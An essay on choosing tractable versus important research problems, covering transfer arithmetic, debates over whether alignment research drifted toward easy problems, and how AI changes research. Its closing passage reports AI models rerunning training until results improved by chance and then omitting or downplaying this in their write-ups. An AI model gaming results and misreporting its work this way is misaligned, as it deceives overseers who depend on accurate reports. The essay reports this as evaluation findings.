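The biologist Peter Medawar called research "the art of the soluble". In a passage quoted in Taylor's *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble* (1991), he says that nobody admires a scientist for failing at a problem beyond his competence. Good scientists, he says, study the most important problems they think they can solve, which is why some of the most important problems in biology were not yet on the agenda. But he did not think solubility was enough. In another passage, collected in Todayinsci's *Sir Peter B. Medawar Quotes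 on Scientist*, he wrote that "dull or piffling problems yield dull or piffling answers".

In a 1986 talk, *You and Your Research*, the mathematician Richard Hamming said that nobody at Bell Labs, where he had spent thirty years, worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. He did not count these as important problems, because nobody had a reasonable way to attack them. This is an odd use of "important", since a disease would stop being an important problem whenever researchers got stuck on it. But Hamming didn't want anyone to forget problems that researchers were stuck on. He said that great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind while they look for an attack, and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them.

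In *How to Solve It*, Pólya (1945) advised people who are stuck on a mathematical problem to try a related, more accessible one. In one of his examples, students have to find the diagonal of a room from its length, width and height. They already know how to find the longest side of a right triangle, so they can work out the diagonal of the floor and then combine it with the height. Pólya warned that people can stray so far that they lose the original problem. To return to it, he advised them to ask whether they have used all the data and the whole condition. A student who stops at the floor's diagonal hasn't used the height. In the landslide programme, the condition includes an hour's warning, but the maps contain no information about time.

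It can be hard to know which easier problem to pick. A commenter on the statistics blog post *solve a simpler version of the problem* (2025) recalled the criticism that Pólya's advice often leaves a stuck student clueless.

In *Problem relaxation as a tactic*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner describes how he made progress by working on an easier problem. He wanted to penalise an AI system for harmful side effects but couldn't define them, so he asked what he would do if he had a complete mathematical description of what people want. It then seemed almost obvious that harm is a loss of the ability to get those things. Nobody has such a description, so he dropped the assumption and instead penalised changes in the system's ability to achieve any of a range of goals. He thought this solved the problems that had stopped him, though he later acknowledged some loopholes. Turner advises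 keeping part of the original difficulty in the easier problem, and says the method doesn't work on badly posed questions.

*In Defense of the Streetlight* (2019), a physicist's blog post, argues that the drunk is right to stay under the lamp, though not for the reason he gives. He would need night-vision goggles to search the dark park, and they are much easier to build under the lamp, where he can see the screws. They may not work well in the park at first, but by then he will have had enough practice to adjust them in the dark. The physicist's own field mostly studies a theory that everyone in it knows can't describe the real world. The physicist concedes that scientists sometimes fool themselves into thinking an easy problem is enough. Some alignment researchers use much the same argument to defend their work on current AI systems.

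### A test for transfer

Suppose a team can spend its next grant on the target problem, with a probability *p* of success, or on an adjacent problem, with a probability *q*. Let *t* be the transfer from the adjacent problem to the target. The team can then expect to contribute *p* by working on the target problem and *q* × *t* by working on the adjacent one. The adjacent problem is the better choice if

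*qt* > *p*, or equivalently *t* > *p*/*q*.

If *p* is 5 percent and *q* is 60 percent, transfer must exceed about 8 percent. In the landslide programme it was 10 percent, so with these odds the maps would narrowly pass, contributing 6 percent against 5, even though the annual report exaggerates their value fivefold.

The test leaves out what people learn from a project whether or not it succeeds. Let *a* be the value of the information and trained people that a project on the adjacent problem produces, and *b* the same for the target problem, both measured as shares of a solution to the target. The adjacent problem is then the better choice if *qt* + *a* > *p* + *b*. If *a* is 1 percent and *b* is 3 percent, the break-even transfer rises to about 12 percent. If the two values are swapped, it falls to 5 percent.

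These benefits count only if someone uses them. Students who learn to make maps add nothing to *a* if they spend the rest of their careers making maps. The value in *b* is lost if a warning team gives up and leaves without writing down why its methods failed, as Wentworth's Alice might.

Work on the adjacent problem may also help only up to a point. If maps can supply at most a tenth of what a warning system needs, ten successful mapping projects will not produce a warning system. A funder therefore has to estimate how much the next project would contribute to the original problem, which may be much less than the first project did.

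### Optimistic guesses

A funder can estimate *q* from the record of similar projects, but has no such record for *t*. The people who guess *t* are usually the ones who want to do the adjacent work. When a *t* of 8 percent is enough to pass the test, they only have to argue that their work is slightly relevant.

Even unbiased guesses can mislead a funder. Suppose 20 teams propose adjacent projects, all with a true transfer of 4 percent, so that none should pass. Every team's guess is off by a factor of three, half too high and half too low, so ten teams estimate 12 percent and pass, while the other ten estimate 1.3 percent and fail. The funder backs the ten that guessed too high, and each contributes an expected 2.4 percent instead of the 5 percent it would have contributed on the target problem.

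The funder could ask for a margin of safety, such as an estimated transfer of three times the break-even level. That threshold would be 25 percent here, and all 20 proposals would fail. But it would also turn away honest teams whose true transfer was 15 percent.

Pessimism about the target problem also makes the test easy to pass. If people estimate *p* at 1 percent instead of 5, the break-even transfer drops below 2 percent.

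### How much harder can the hard problem be?

Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, argues that such pessimism needs a special reason. He defines tractability as the expected share of a problem solved by doubling the resources spent on it, and takes 10 percent as a baseline. He also assumes logarithmic returns, so each further doubling solves about the same share.

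On these assumptions, solving 10 percent of a problem ten times less tractable than the baseline would take ten doublings of resources, or about 1,000 times as much. Kwa thinks that most problems that can be solved at all are easier than that. One doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but important problems that easy are rare. That leaves a hundredfold range of tractability. If two problems within that range receive equal resources, the break-even transfer is at least 1 percent.

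Logarithmic returns also imply that one more team adds less to a crowded problem. Suppose a doubling solves 1 percent of the landslide-warning problem and 12 percent of the mapping problem, which is the same ratio as 5 to 60. The break-even transfer then depends on where the ten teams already are:

| Teams on warning | Teams on mapping | Gain from one more warning team | Gain from one more mapping team | Break-even transfer |
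| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 2 | 0.17% | 7.0% | 2% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.26% | 3.2% | 8% |
| 1 | 9 | 1.0% | 1.8% | 55% |

With transfer at 10 percent, the province should add a mapping team in the first year but not in the sixth. People could keep giving the same reason for mapping long after it stopped being a good one.

Kwa lists several exceptions. Returns may follow a different curve, a problem may be impossible to solve, or nobody may have a plan of attack, as in Hamming's example of teleportation. One commenter called logarithmic returns an "ignorance prior", a starting assumption for someone who knows little about a problem's structure. Vaccine spending early in the COVID-19 pandemic didn't fit that assumption. Doubling it from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, while doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference. Similarly,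 if a warning team can't learn anything until it has sensors on a hundred slopes, a second team with ten sensors doesn't help, and the table doesn't apply.

Estimates of *p* can also go out of date quickly. One of Kwa's examples of a really difficult problem was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's AI model Claude. His approach also fits Pólya's advice. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might work together.

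### When to stop practising

The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt used to start each project with the easy parts. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, he says he often reached the hard part, found a fundamental obstacle and had to scrap the plan, including the easy work he had finished. He now starts with whatever gives the most information per unit of time. He went from more than a year of little progress to finishing a project every four months, though he had made other changes too.

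The most informative step is sometimes an easier one. Suppose a project succeeds only if two tasks both succeed. One takes 12 hours and has a 90 percent chance of success, and the other takes 2 hours and has a 65 percent chance. Starting with the long task saves 0.2 hours on average, because one time in ten it fails and the short one can be skipped. Starting with the short task saves 4.2 hours on average (35 percent of 12).

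Suppose that the province's maps would take two years and that their only purpose is to support a warning system. A six-month study of old sensor records could show whether slopes give any measurable sign an hour before they fail, and there is a 40 percent chance that they do. Anyone who starts with the maps because they are sure to work therefore has a 60 percent chance of making maps that serve no purpose. Doing the study first saves an average of 1.2 years of mapping.

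Steinhardt also recommends studying simplified versions of a problem, because they can rule out whole approaches to the original. This suggests that a team should keep working on the easier problem only while the results could change what it does about the target problem, and only while it learns this faster than it would from a direct attempt. The first map might show that most landslides start on clay, so the warning team would know where to put its sensors. If everyone can predict what the thirtieth map will show, the team should stop. Similarly, the drunk should leave the lamp once his main doubt is whether the goggles work in the dark.

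A failed attempt on the target problem isn't necessarily a reason to go back to practising on easier ones. Steinhardt points out that a failed experiment may have tested only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out an idea. To rule the idea out, researchers need to understand why the experiment failed.

### Too many people on the hard problem

A field can also put too many people on a famous hard problem. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models scientists who decide whether to leave their everyday work and join a race in which the first to finish gets all the credit. Some of the credit a newcomer hopes to win would otherwise have gone to a rival, so joining can benefit the newcomer even when it adds little for everyone else.

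In one of their examples, a renowned scholar and a mid-career colleague could both try to decipher a prehistoric inscription. The solution is worth 20 units of credit, and each of them would have to spend 4 units to get started. The scholar expects a net gain of 11 by working alone. If the colleague joins, the colleague expects to gain 1 and the scholar 6, so their total falls from 11 to 7, but the expected time to a solution falls by a third. That trade could easily be worthwhile in an epidemic, but probably not for an inscription. In the model, too few people may also enter, so a funder can't tell from a problem's fame whether it needs more people.

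Another of their examples shows how publishing partial results can leave too few people working on the later part of a problem. Two microbiologists want to know how a bacterium spread from songbirds to poultry. They first have to find the mutations responsible and then work out how those mutations act. The second stage costs more to start and earns half as much credit. If they can publish after the first stage, both work on that stage, but only the better-equipped one continues to the second. If only a full solution earned credit, both would work to the end.

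Bergstrom and colleagues conclude that publishing partial results can leave society worse off. But with their numbers, withholding results brings the solution only about 5 percent sooner on average, and the cost of the duplicated work appears to outweigh that gain. A subsidy that cuts the cost of starting the second stage from 6 units to 5 would work better. Both scientists would keep working on the problem while still publishing everything, and the average time to a solution would fall by nearly a quarter.

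### Do people come back?

Economics is a good field for checking whether researchers return to the harder problem. Economists often make unrealistic assumptions to solve their models, and many have said that the assumptions were temporary. Cherrier's *The Price of Virtue* collects examples from the 1930s onwards. In 1978 Allan Gibbard and Hal Varian argued that if economists simplified only because their techniques were limited, their models should become more realistic as techniques improved.

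Many economists had assumed perfect competition, in which no firm has any power over prices. In 1977 Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz published a solvable model without this assumption, and others used it to study trade, growth and where firms locate. But the model made other simplifications. It assumed, for example, that firms were identical, and it couldn't represent firms that act strategically against one another.

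Other assumptions lasted much longer. Robert Solow complained in 1986 that for more than a century economists had automatically assumed that markets clear, meaning that supply matches demand. In one well-known model, the best tax rate on capital is, unrealistically, zero. In 2012 Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez thought the model had survived because nobody had a tractable alternative.

Researchers did not always return to the harder problem when better tools arrived. By the late 1990s cheap, fast computers had made numerical methods common, but the computational economist Kenneth Judd complained that journal editors were reluctant to accept numerical results as adequate proof. Paul Krugman wrote that economists had made some silly assumptions so often that those assumptions had come to seem natural. Cherrier calls such cases "tractability traps".

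Cherrier presents these ideas as hypotheses and doesn't count how many assumptions economists later dropped. Most of the examples also come from an academic discipline, where nobody had promised to solve a practical problem by a deadline. Still, the ideas suggest that a funder could ask any team that wants to start with an easier problem to write down which simplification it intends to drop, and which result or tool would allow it to do so. If that result or tool arrives and the team keeps the simplification, it needs a new justification.

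## Has AI alignment research moved toward tractable problems?

Most alignment researchers now study AI systems that already exist, and few work directly on how to align systems far beyond human ability. Critics and defenders of the field largely agree on this but disagree about how much the work on present systems will help with later ones.

### The charge

Wentworth makes the harshest accusation. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he says that the large majority of AI safety researchers and activists now pursue easy problems. He had hoped that alignment would acquire a paradigm and then advance much faster, but he thinks the one that has partly formed is centered on those easy problems.

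Wentworth takes this as given, because answering every researcher's reasons for their own work would take hundreds of pages. He instead refers readers to a series of his own posts and to a 2022 post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on how various plans miss the hard parts of alignment.

Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett made a narrower claim in *PSA*, which they published on 12 June 2026 after talking to someone who assumed that much of the safety community was working out how to align superintelligent AI. They listed the people they knew of who were doing so:

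- the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is pursuing a theoretical idea of Paul Christiano's
- probably Sequent, an organisation announced the day before
- parts of Google DeepMind
- some scattered academics and independent researchers

They wrote that much of the rest of the community does indirect work, such as testing what models can do, assessing risks, advising on policy, or developing "control", ways to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. In a later edit, they called their original title unnecessarily provocative and acknowledged that much of this work, perhaps all of it, indirectly serves the same goal. They took no position on whether the balance was a mistake, and noted that neither of them works on alignment.

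An earlier post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, makes a similar complaint but expresses strong scepticism about Christiano's theoretical research, which Nguyen and Barnett put at the top of their list. The post argues that alignment is likely to be solved through experiments, often with crude tricks, because nearly all progress in deep learning has come that way.

### From theory to ChatGPT

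The most detailed account of how the field changed is *What just happened?*, a critical history by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021. It begins with MIRI's theorists, who also simplified the problem, but did so to isolate the hard part. In 2015 Soares said their guiding question was what they would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler.

Around the time OpenAI started, some alignment researchers turned to experiments with machine learning. By about 2018 they had three similar proposals for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check. One was debate, which Wentworth's Bob works on.

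According to *What just happened?*, the engineering soon had little to do with these proposals. The researchers behind them mostly worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's behaviour and training makes the behaviour they prefer more likely. They started with simple behaviours in toy environments and eventually produced InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions.

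Other researchers at OpenAI were building WebGPT, a model that could browse the web. The post's author remembers a colleague describing it as an alignment project, roughly because models that can look things up will be more honest. ChatGPT later used techniques from InstructGPT and, as far as the author knows, much of WebGPT's code. Its launch brought many billions of dollars into AI. The author concludes that the RLHF papers differ very little from what a far-sighted person would have done just to make AI more capable.

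This history resembles tractability substitution more closely than anything in Wentworth's post. The researchers still described their goal as alignment, but they moved to work that produced results, and some made generous claims about how it helped. But the post that recounts this history relies partly on memory and on guesses about other people's motives, and its author now favours theoretical work.

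RLHF also achieved part of what the field had promised by helping to make current models follow instructions. Whether its backers overstated its value depends on how well it works once models can do things that the people rating them can't judge.

### Reasons other than easy results

A reply to *PSA* gives reasons for the shift that have little to do with easy results. According to the reply, incremental work attracted more investment partly because people became interested in aligning slightly superhuman systems and then "building the plane as we fly it", and research on detecting misalignment grew partly because people expected better examples of misalignment to lead to better remedies.

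Another commenter, who defended ARC's theoretical work, added that incremental research naturally looks more attractive as AI improves, because present problems become more like the long-term ones. In the landslide programme, the equivalent would be moving teams to mapping because a new kind of map had begun to show when slopes would fail.

Theory may also have lost support because of how AI developed. One commenter argued that researchers once expected to need a deep understanding of intelligence before they could build it, and hoped to use that understanding to steer it. Companies then made language models highly capable largely by trial and error, with more data and computing power, which made the role of a general theory harder to see. The commenter who defended ARC disagreed, because ARC intends its methods for language models and many theorists had long believed that such models could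 reach human-level intelligence.

Career incentives could also have contributed. A project's purpose can change while its description stays the same. Suppose a charity funds a team to prevent superintelligent AI from deceiving people. The team needs something to study now, so it tests whether current chatbots deceive users in staged scenarios. A company that wants to sell a chatbot needs much the same test. After a few years, the team may be helping companies decide whether a product is fit for release, while its grant applications still describe the danger from superintelligence. The tests may be well worth doing, but the company would probably have paid for them, and the charity could have funded work that no company wants.

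One commenter on *PSA* saw a "silent shift" from alignment to what they called meta-alignment, work that might help someone solve alignment later. They worried that some of this work reflected the streetlight effect, but thought there were reasonable arguments that it could eventually lead to a solution.

### Prioritisation or avoidance?

Two later reviewers of *The Field of AI Alignment* disagreed about its value. One gave it a negative score and argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correctly prioritising problems by tractability. This reviewer agreed that AI companies have incentives to believe alignment is easy and that streetlighting is sometimes a problem, but thought that most of the post expressed a preference for the methods of physics, and that it got checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of people on a leading training programme.

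The review also repeats Leo Gao's comment on the original post that in many fields most work is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. If so, a large amount of unhelpful research doesn't show that alignment is in worse shape than other fields. It would still matter to a funder if the few people doing good work were short of money.

According to the review, Wentworth's post has divided even people who share his taste for theory, such as those around ILIAD, a conference he had praised. The review cites Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's complaint that Wentworth doesn't make the effort to understand what he criticises. A blanket dismissal is also of little use to a funder, who has to choose between particular projects.

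The other reviewer gave the post a positive score and found its account of streetlighting insightful, but objected to its assumption that researchers should start from the goal and work backwards. The reviewer thinks someone with well-developed curiosity and judgment can do great alignment work without directly trying to solve the problem, and would rather treat alignment as a field that seeks deep scientific understanding than as one that aims to solve a particular large problem.

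If alignment researchers described their work as driven by curiosity, much of the criticism that it has drifted toward tractable problems would no longer apply. But people who fund the work to prevent a disaster would need to know that the researchers had a different purpose. They might still decide that curiosity-driven research was the best way to prevent one.

### What head counts can show

*A layman-friendly summary of alignment research* puts the number of AI safety researchers worldwide at 1,250 in 2025. The leading AI companies employed more than 17,000 people. The summary estimates there was at most one safety researcher for every 300 AI researchers and engineers. In 2023, 3.3 percent of scientific publications on AI were about safety, broadly defined.

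These figures show that safety is a small field, but not how its members divide their time. The long reply to *PSA* estimates that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, including work on current models. Three hundred would be about a quarter of the 1,250, although the estimates come from different years and may use different definitions. Nguyen and Barnett's list would presumably give a much smaller number, because it leaves out most work on current models.

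The boundary is also hard to draw consistently. Nguyen and Barnett count some of Google DeepMind's debate research as direct work, while Wentworth uses debate as his example of an easy problem. One commenter asked why debate should count if similar research on current models doesn't. The commenter thought debate clearly wouldn't work at every level of ability, and pointed out that it only produces a training signal, which isn't enough to align a system.

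Even an exact count would not show whether people were working on the right problems. Suppose that 50 researchers work directly on the target problem and 300 work on present systems. Each has one project, with the same chances of success as in the earlier test for transfer: 5 percent on the target problem and 60 percent on an adjacent one. If a successful project on the target problem counts as 1, the 50 direct researchers can expect to contribute 2.5. The contribution of the other 300 depends on transfer:

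| Transfer from present systems | Expected contribution of the 300 | What they would contribute on the target problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.8 | 15 |
| 5% | 9 | 15 |
| 10% | 18 | 15 |
| 30% | 54 | 15 |

If transfer is 1 percent, these 300 people would achieve about eight times as much by switching to the target problem. At 30 percent, switching would waste most of what they could contribute. The head count is the same in every row. The example ignores crowding, which would make a mass switch less attractive.

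### How far do results carry over?

People can disagree about transfer because they have different future systems in mind. One commenter on *PSA* distinguished methods that should work for AI of any ability from methods that only need to work on the earliest superintelligent systems. The commenter thought the second kind might be much easier to find, and might be enough if those early systems had time to work out how to align their successors. A study of today's models could help a lot with systems slightly above human level but very little with systems far beyond it.

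Critics expect little of this work to transfer to stronger models because, as another commenter reconstructed their view, the easiest ways to improve current models depend on those models being weak. On this view, researchers who aim to align current systems are drawn to methods that will stop working as models get stronger. For example, a person grading a model's answers can catch its mistakes only while she understands the subject at least as well as the model does.

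The long reply to *PSA* says that many current techniques and lessons will probably remain important for stronger systems. Examples include supervision methods, tests for bad behaviour, and studies of whether training a model to be honest in one setting makes it honest in others. The reply also says that there is a real chance such methods will break down if AI suddenly improves very fast, and that people in the field underrate foundational work. It expects more to carry over than Wentworth does, but neither expects everything to.

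Both sides can draw different conclusions from the same steady progress, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose that 80 percent of a method's benefit survives each new generation of models. If researchers never revise the method, only about 33 percent is left after five generations (0.8⁵), but if they can see what broke each time and repair it, they never fall more than 20 percent behind. In that case, present research would be valuable even if no single result lasted, because it would keep researchers able to make the next repair.

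Trial and error works only if people notice each failure and survive it. Commenters on *PSA* debated this using examples from the history of technology. Nicolas Appert invented canning about 50 years before germ theory explained why it worked, and steam engines came about a century before thermodynamics. But one commenter thought that trial and error without theory could not have produced the atomic bomb or stealth aircraft at any realistic cost. Another pointed out that earlier inventors' mistakes did limited harm, citing an explosion in Alfred Nobel's laboratory that killed five people. Germ theory might have let Appert get canning right on his first attempt. Succeeding on the first attempt would matter far more for AI if the first serious failure could not be undone.

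Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a safety researcher, thinks there will be many attempts. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an early 2026 article in Transformer, reports that he left his job because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work, and that he expects current strategies to be enough. He argues that progress has been very smooth, and that new models cost too much and improve too slowly during training for any one of them to gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the target problem is close to solved, and it hardly matters that few people work on it directly.

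Other evidence from 2026 is encouraging but doesn't cover the systems that critics worry about. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also been more aligned on several measures, including compliance with written specifications for their behaviour, but that alignment has not improved enough to match the higher stakes. The post describes its author's intuitions. Companies also revise their training methods from one model to the next, so the trend combines the effects of older methods that still work with those of new work. It is good evidence that researchers have kept repairing their methods, but weak evidence that any particular method will keep working on more capable models.

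*How hard a problem is alignment?* reaches a similar view by comparing how many person-years different problems require. It argues that AI safety is harder than steam engines were but probably easier than the Apollo programme, and offers a guess that the work is 10 to 20 percent done. It also argues that several older worries don't apply to language models, but that researchers still probably won't finish in time.

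Several people who work on current systems agree that they haven't yet faced the hardest test. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because models aren't really superhuman yet. His colleague Evan Hubinger also thinks the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, said basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but many things start to break down once models are far beyond human ability.

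These people know the systems well, and some have reason to defend their own work, so it matters that they concede this much. But their forecasts don't measure transfer. Researchers could measure part of it by applying a method developed on an older model, unchanged, to a newer one and checking how much of the benefit survives. A good result would narrow the disagreement about the next generation of models, but it would be weaker evidence about systems that can hide their mistakes from the people testing them.

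### Could solving a problem do harm?

Even high transfer would not satisfy Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI safety. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough to hold back an AI system until someone solves it. One example is a chatbot that helps terrorists build biological weapons. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may release a system without noticing that the problem remains.

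If researchers solve a legible problem, leaders will release powerful AI sooner, which leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may have little value or even do harm. He thinks the most important task is to make illegible problems legible, which he considers almost as good as solving them. He also suspects that researchers and funders neglect illegible problems because they, like leaders, have trouble seeing them.

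His argument adds a cost to the earlier test for transfer. Let *c* be the harm from earlier release if the adjacent project succeeds, measured as a share of a solution to the target problem. The adjacent problem is then the better choice only if

*q*(*t* − *c*) > *p*.

With *q* at 60 percent, *p* at 5 percent and *t* at 10 percent, the decision reverses if *c* is more than about 1.7 percent. Nobody knows the real value of *c*, but even a small one could eliminate a narrow advantage for the easier problem.

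In Dai's summary, Christiano defends RLHF by arguing that researchers may have to align current models before they can learn to align much stronger ones, so the legible problem is a step toward the less legible one. Dai questions how much the second problem depends on the first, and asks whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer to work on.

Christiano also argued, in a passage quoted in *What just happened?*, that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, making change slower at first but more abrupt later. The post replies that safety researchers have used this kind of reasoning to justify speeding up one ingredient of AI after another, each time assuming that some other ingredient would hold progress back, until little was left to hold it back.

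Wentworth agreed with part of Dai's argument, but he worried mainly that people often solve legible problems in ways that make the illegible ones worse, and he too cited RLHF. He was suspicious of any argument that an improvement shouldn't be made because other people might respond badly to it. Dai answered that the usual argument against making AI more capable has the same form.

The most direct objection is that leaders don't stop for problems they already understand. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving the company's chatbot, Grok. Another expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20 percent chance of catastrophic safety problems. If leaders do behave this way, solving a legible problem doesn't bring release forward, so *c* is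 close to zero and the work is as useful as it looks.

Dai replied that his argument could be limited to problems that are likely to delay a release in practice. The narrower argument is more plausible but harder to use, because a funder has to predict which problems will cause delays. Researchers who work on current models might accept his reasoning and still carry on as before. They may think that company leaders don't yet understand the problems being studied but will as AI improves, and that solutions should be ready by then.

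## Does doing research with AI strengthen or weaken the effect?

AI systems do a growing share of research, including research on AI itself, and this changes which problems are easy. They improve fastest at work that a computer can score, which gives researchers another reason to choose such work. But AI has also solved problems that people had failed to solve for generations, and researchers no longer need to avoid a hard problem once AI has made it tractable.

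### Scientists who use AI

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines how AI affects what scientists study. The final version, accepted by *Nature*, covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. It excludes computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop the AI methods themselves. A language model identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75 percent of the total, from their titles and abstracts.

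Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But their papers, taken together, covered a narrower range of topics.

To measure that range, Hao and colleagues used a text model that represents each paper as a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a discipline, found the centre of the group and measured the distance from there to the most remote paper. If the papers lie at points **p**₁ to **p**ₙ and their average is **c**, the breadth of the group is

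max ‖**p**ᵢ − **c**‖.

They did the same for 1,000 papers that didn't use AI and repeated the comparison 1,000 times. The median breadth was 4.63 percent smaller for papers that used AI. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields.

The 4.63 percent figure is a distance, so it doesn't mean that 4.63 percent of topics disappeared. Each measurement also depends on a single outlying paper, but a second measure, based on how evenly papers are spread across topics, gave a similar result.

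The amount of available data appeared to be a major factor in whether researchers used AI on a topic, while the topic's funding priority and earlier impact had almost nothing to do with it. Hao and colleagues warn that speeding up work "under the lamp post" of data-rich subjects draws science away from foundational questions, such as those about origins, where data are scarce.

The design can't show that science as a whole has narrowed, because it only compares papers that use AI with papers that don't, and the first group is tiny. If AI users wrote extra papers on data-rich topics while everyone else carried on, their papers would look narrow but no topic would lose researchers. Papers that use AI may also lie closer together partly because their abstracts share terms such as "neural network".

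The study also cannot establish that AI caused the career advantages. The career analysis counted a scientist as an AI user if any of her papers used AI, so prolific scientists were more likely to be counted. If every paper had the same 0.75 percent chance of using AI, someone with 100 papers would have a 53 percent chance of being counted as a user, and someone with 3 papers about 2 percent. The advantages remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they could not fully establish cause and effect.

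Most of the AI in these papers was also older. Common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and principal component analysis, which many people would call statistics rather than AI. The results for language models are preliminary, and a system that plans and runs its own experiments could affect topic choice differently.

### Who chooses the problem?

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that such systems have the same bias. It attributes this to the McNamara fallacy, in which people measure what is easy to measure, ignore the rest and eventually decide that the rest doesn't exist. AI methods need a number to optimize, such as a loss or a reward, and usually a lot of data. People who want to use AI therefore look for problems that have both, and the system works on the problems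 they chose.

Their main example is the search for solid materials that carry ions in batteries. An existing AI system can propose materials with whatever property a user specifies. Researchers can ask for high ionic conductivity, but the material also has to stay stable where it touches other parts of the battery, and factories have to be able to make it in bulk. Someone still has to decide which of these requirements is holding batteries back, because the AI system doesn't.

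They cite the study by Hao and colleagues as their evidence that this has already narrowed science, so the two papers don't support the claim independently. In their own experiment on a related problem, they asked 12 leading models from four providers to generate hypotheses in two scientific fields, and the answers converged. Using several companies' models may therefore add less variety than a funder would hope.

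Bisht and colleagues also point out that published papers leave out most failures. This omission would matter more for a target problem than for an adjacent one, because much of what people know about a target problem is which methods didn't work. In one case they cite, a machine learning model trained on unpublished failed experiments beat experienced chemists at predicting how to make new compounds.

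They limit their argument to the natural sciences. They don't dispute that AI can make discoveries on its own in mathematics, where software can confirm a proof or report the error within seconds.

### Faster progress where success has a score

Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. This works well for code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

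AI would widen the gap between tractable and less tractable problems even if it were equally good at analysing both. Suppose a mapping project in the landslide programme takes 4 months, all of it analysis, while a test of a warning method takes 36 months, including 30 spent waiting for a slope to fail. If AI makes analysis ten times faster, a map takes 12 days, but a warning test still takes 30.6 months. A mapping team could then finish about 77 maps in the time of one warning test, up from 9.

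The cheaper maps are a real gain, and they also make mapping look better on the transfer test. But the province will also be quicker to reach the limit of what maps can contribute, and the official who renews the grants will see a much larger difference in output.

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up research at a leading company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

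Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these conclusions.

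An index of benchmark scores doesn't measure whether work that benchmarks don't cover has sped up too. METR looked at some of that work in a later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Another task was to design new AI evaluations, which is a common kind of safety research. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. But the newest models were "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

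Figures from inside AI companies also suggest that benchmarks overstate what models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than benchmarks in many ways, so the difficulty of scoring it explains only part of this gap.

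### Open-ended research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could make a discovery of their own. Epoch AI asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new way to train a language model after its initial training, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. It judged their methods against a recent human one that neither model had seen, in which an AI system learns from its own earlier mistakes.

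After an adjustment for its method's slowness, Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both then reran nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. They wrote in their working notes that this would inflate the results, but Sol left the reruns out of its write-up and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing in its own.

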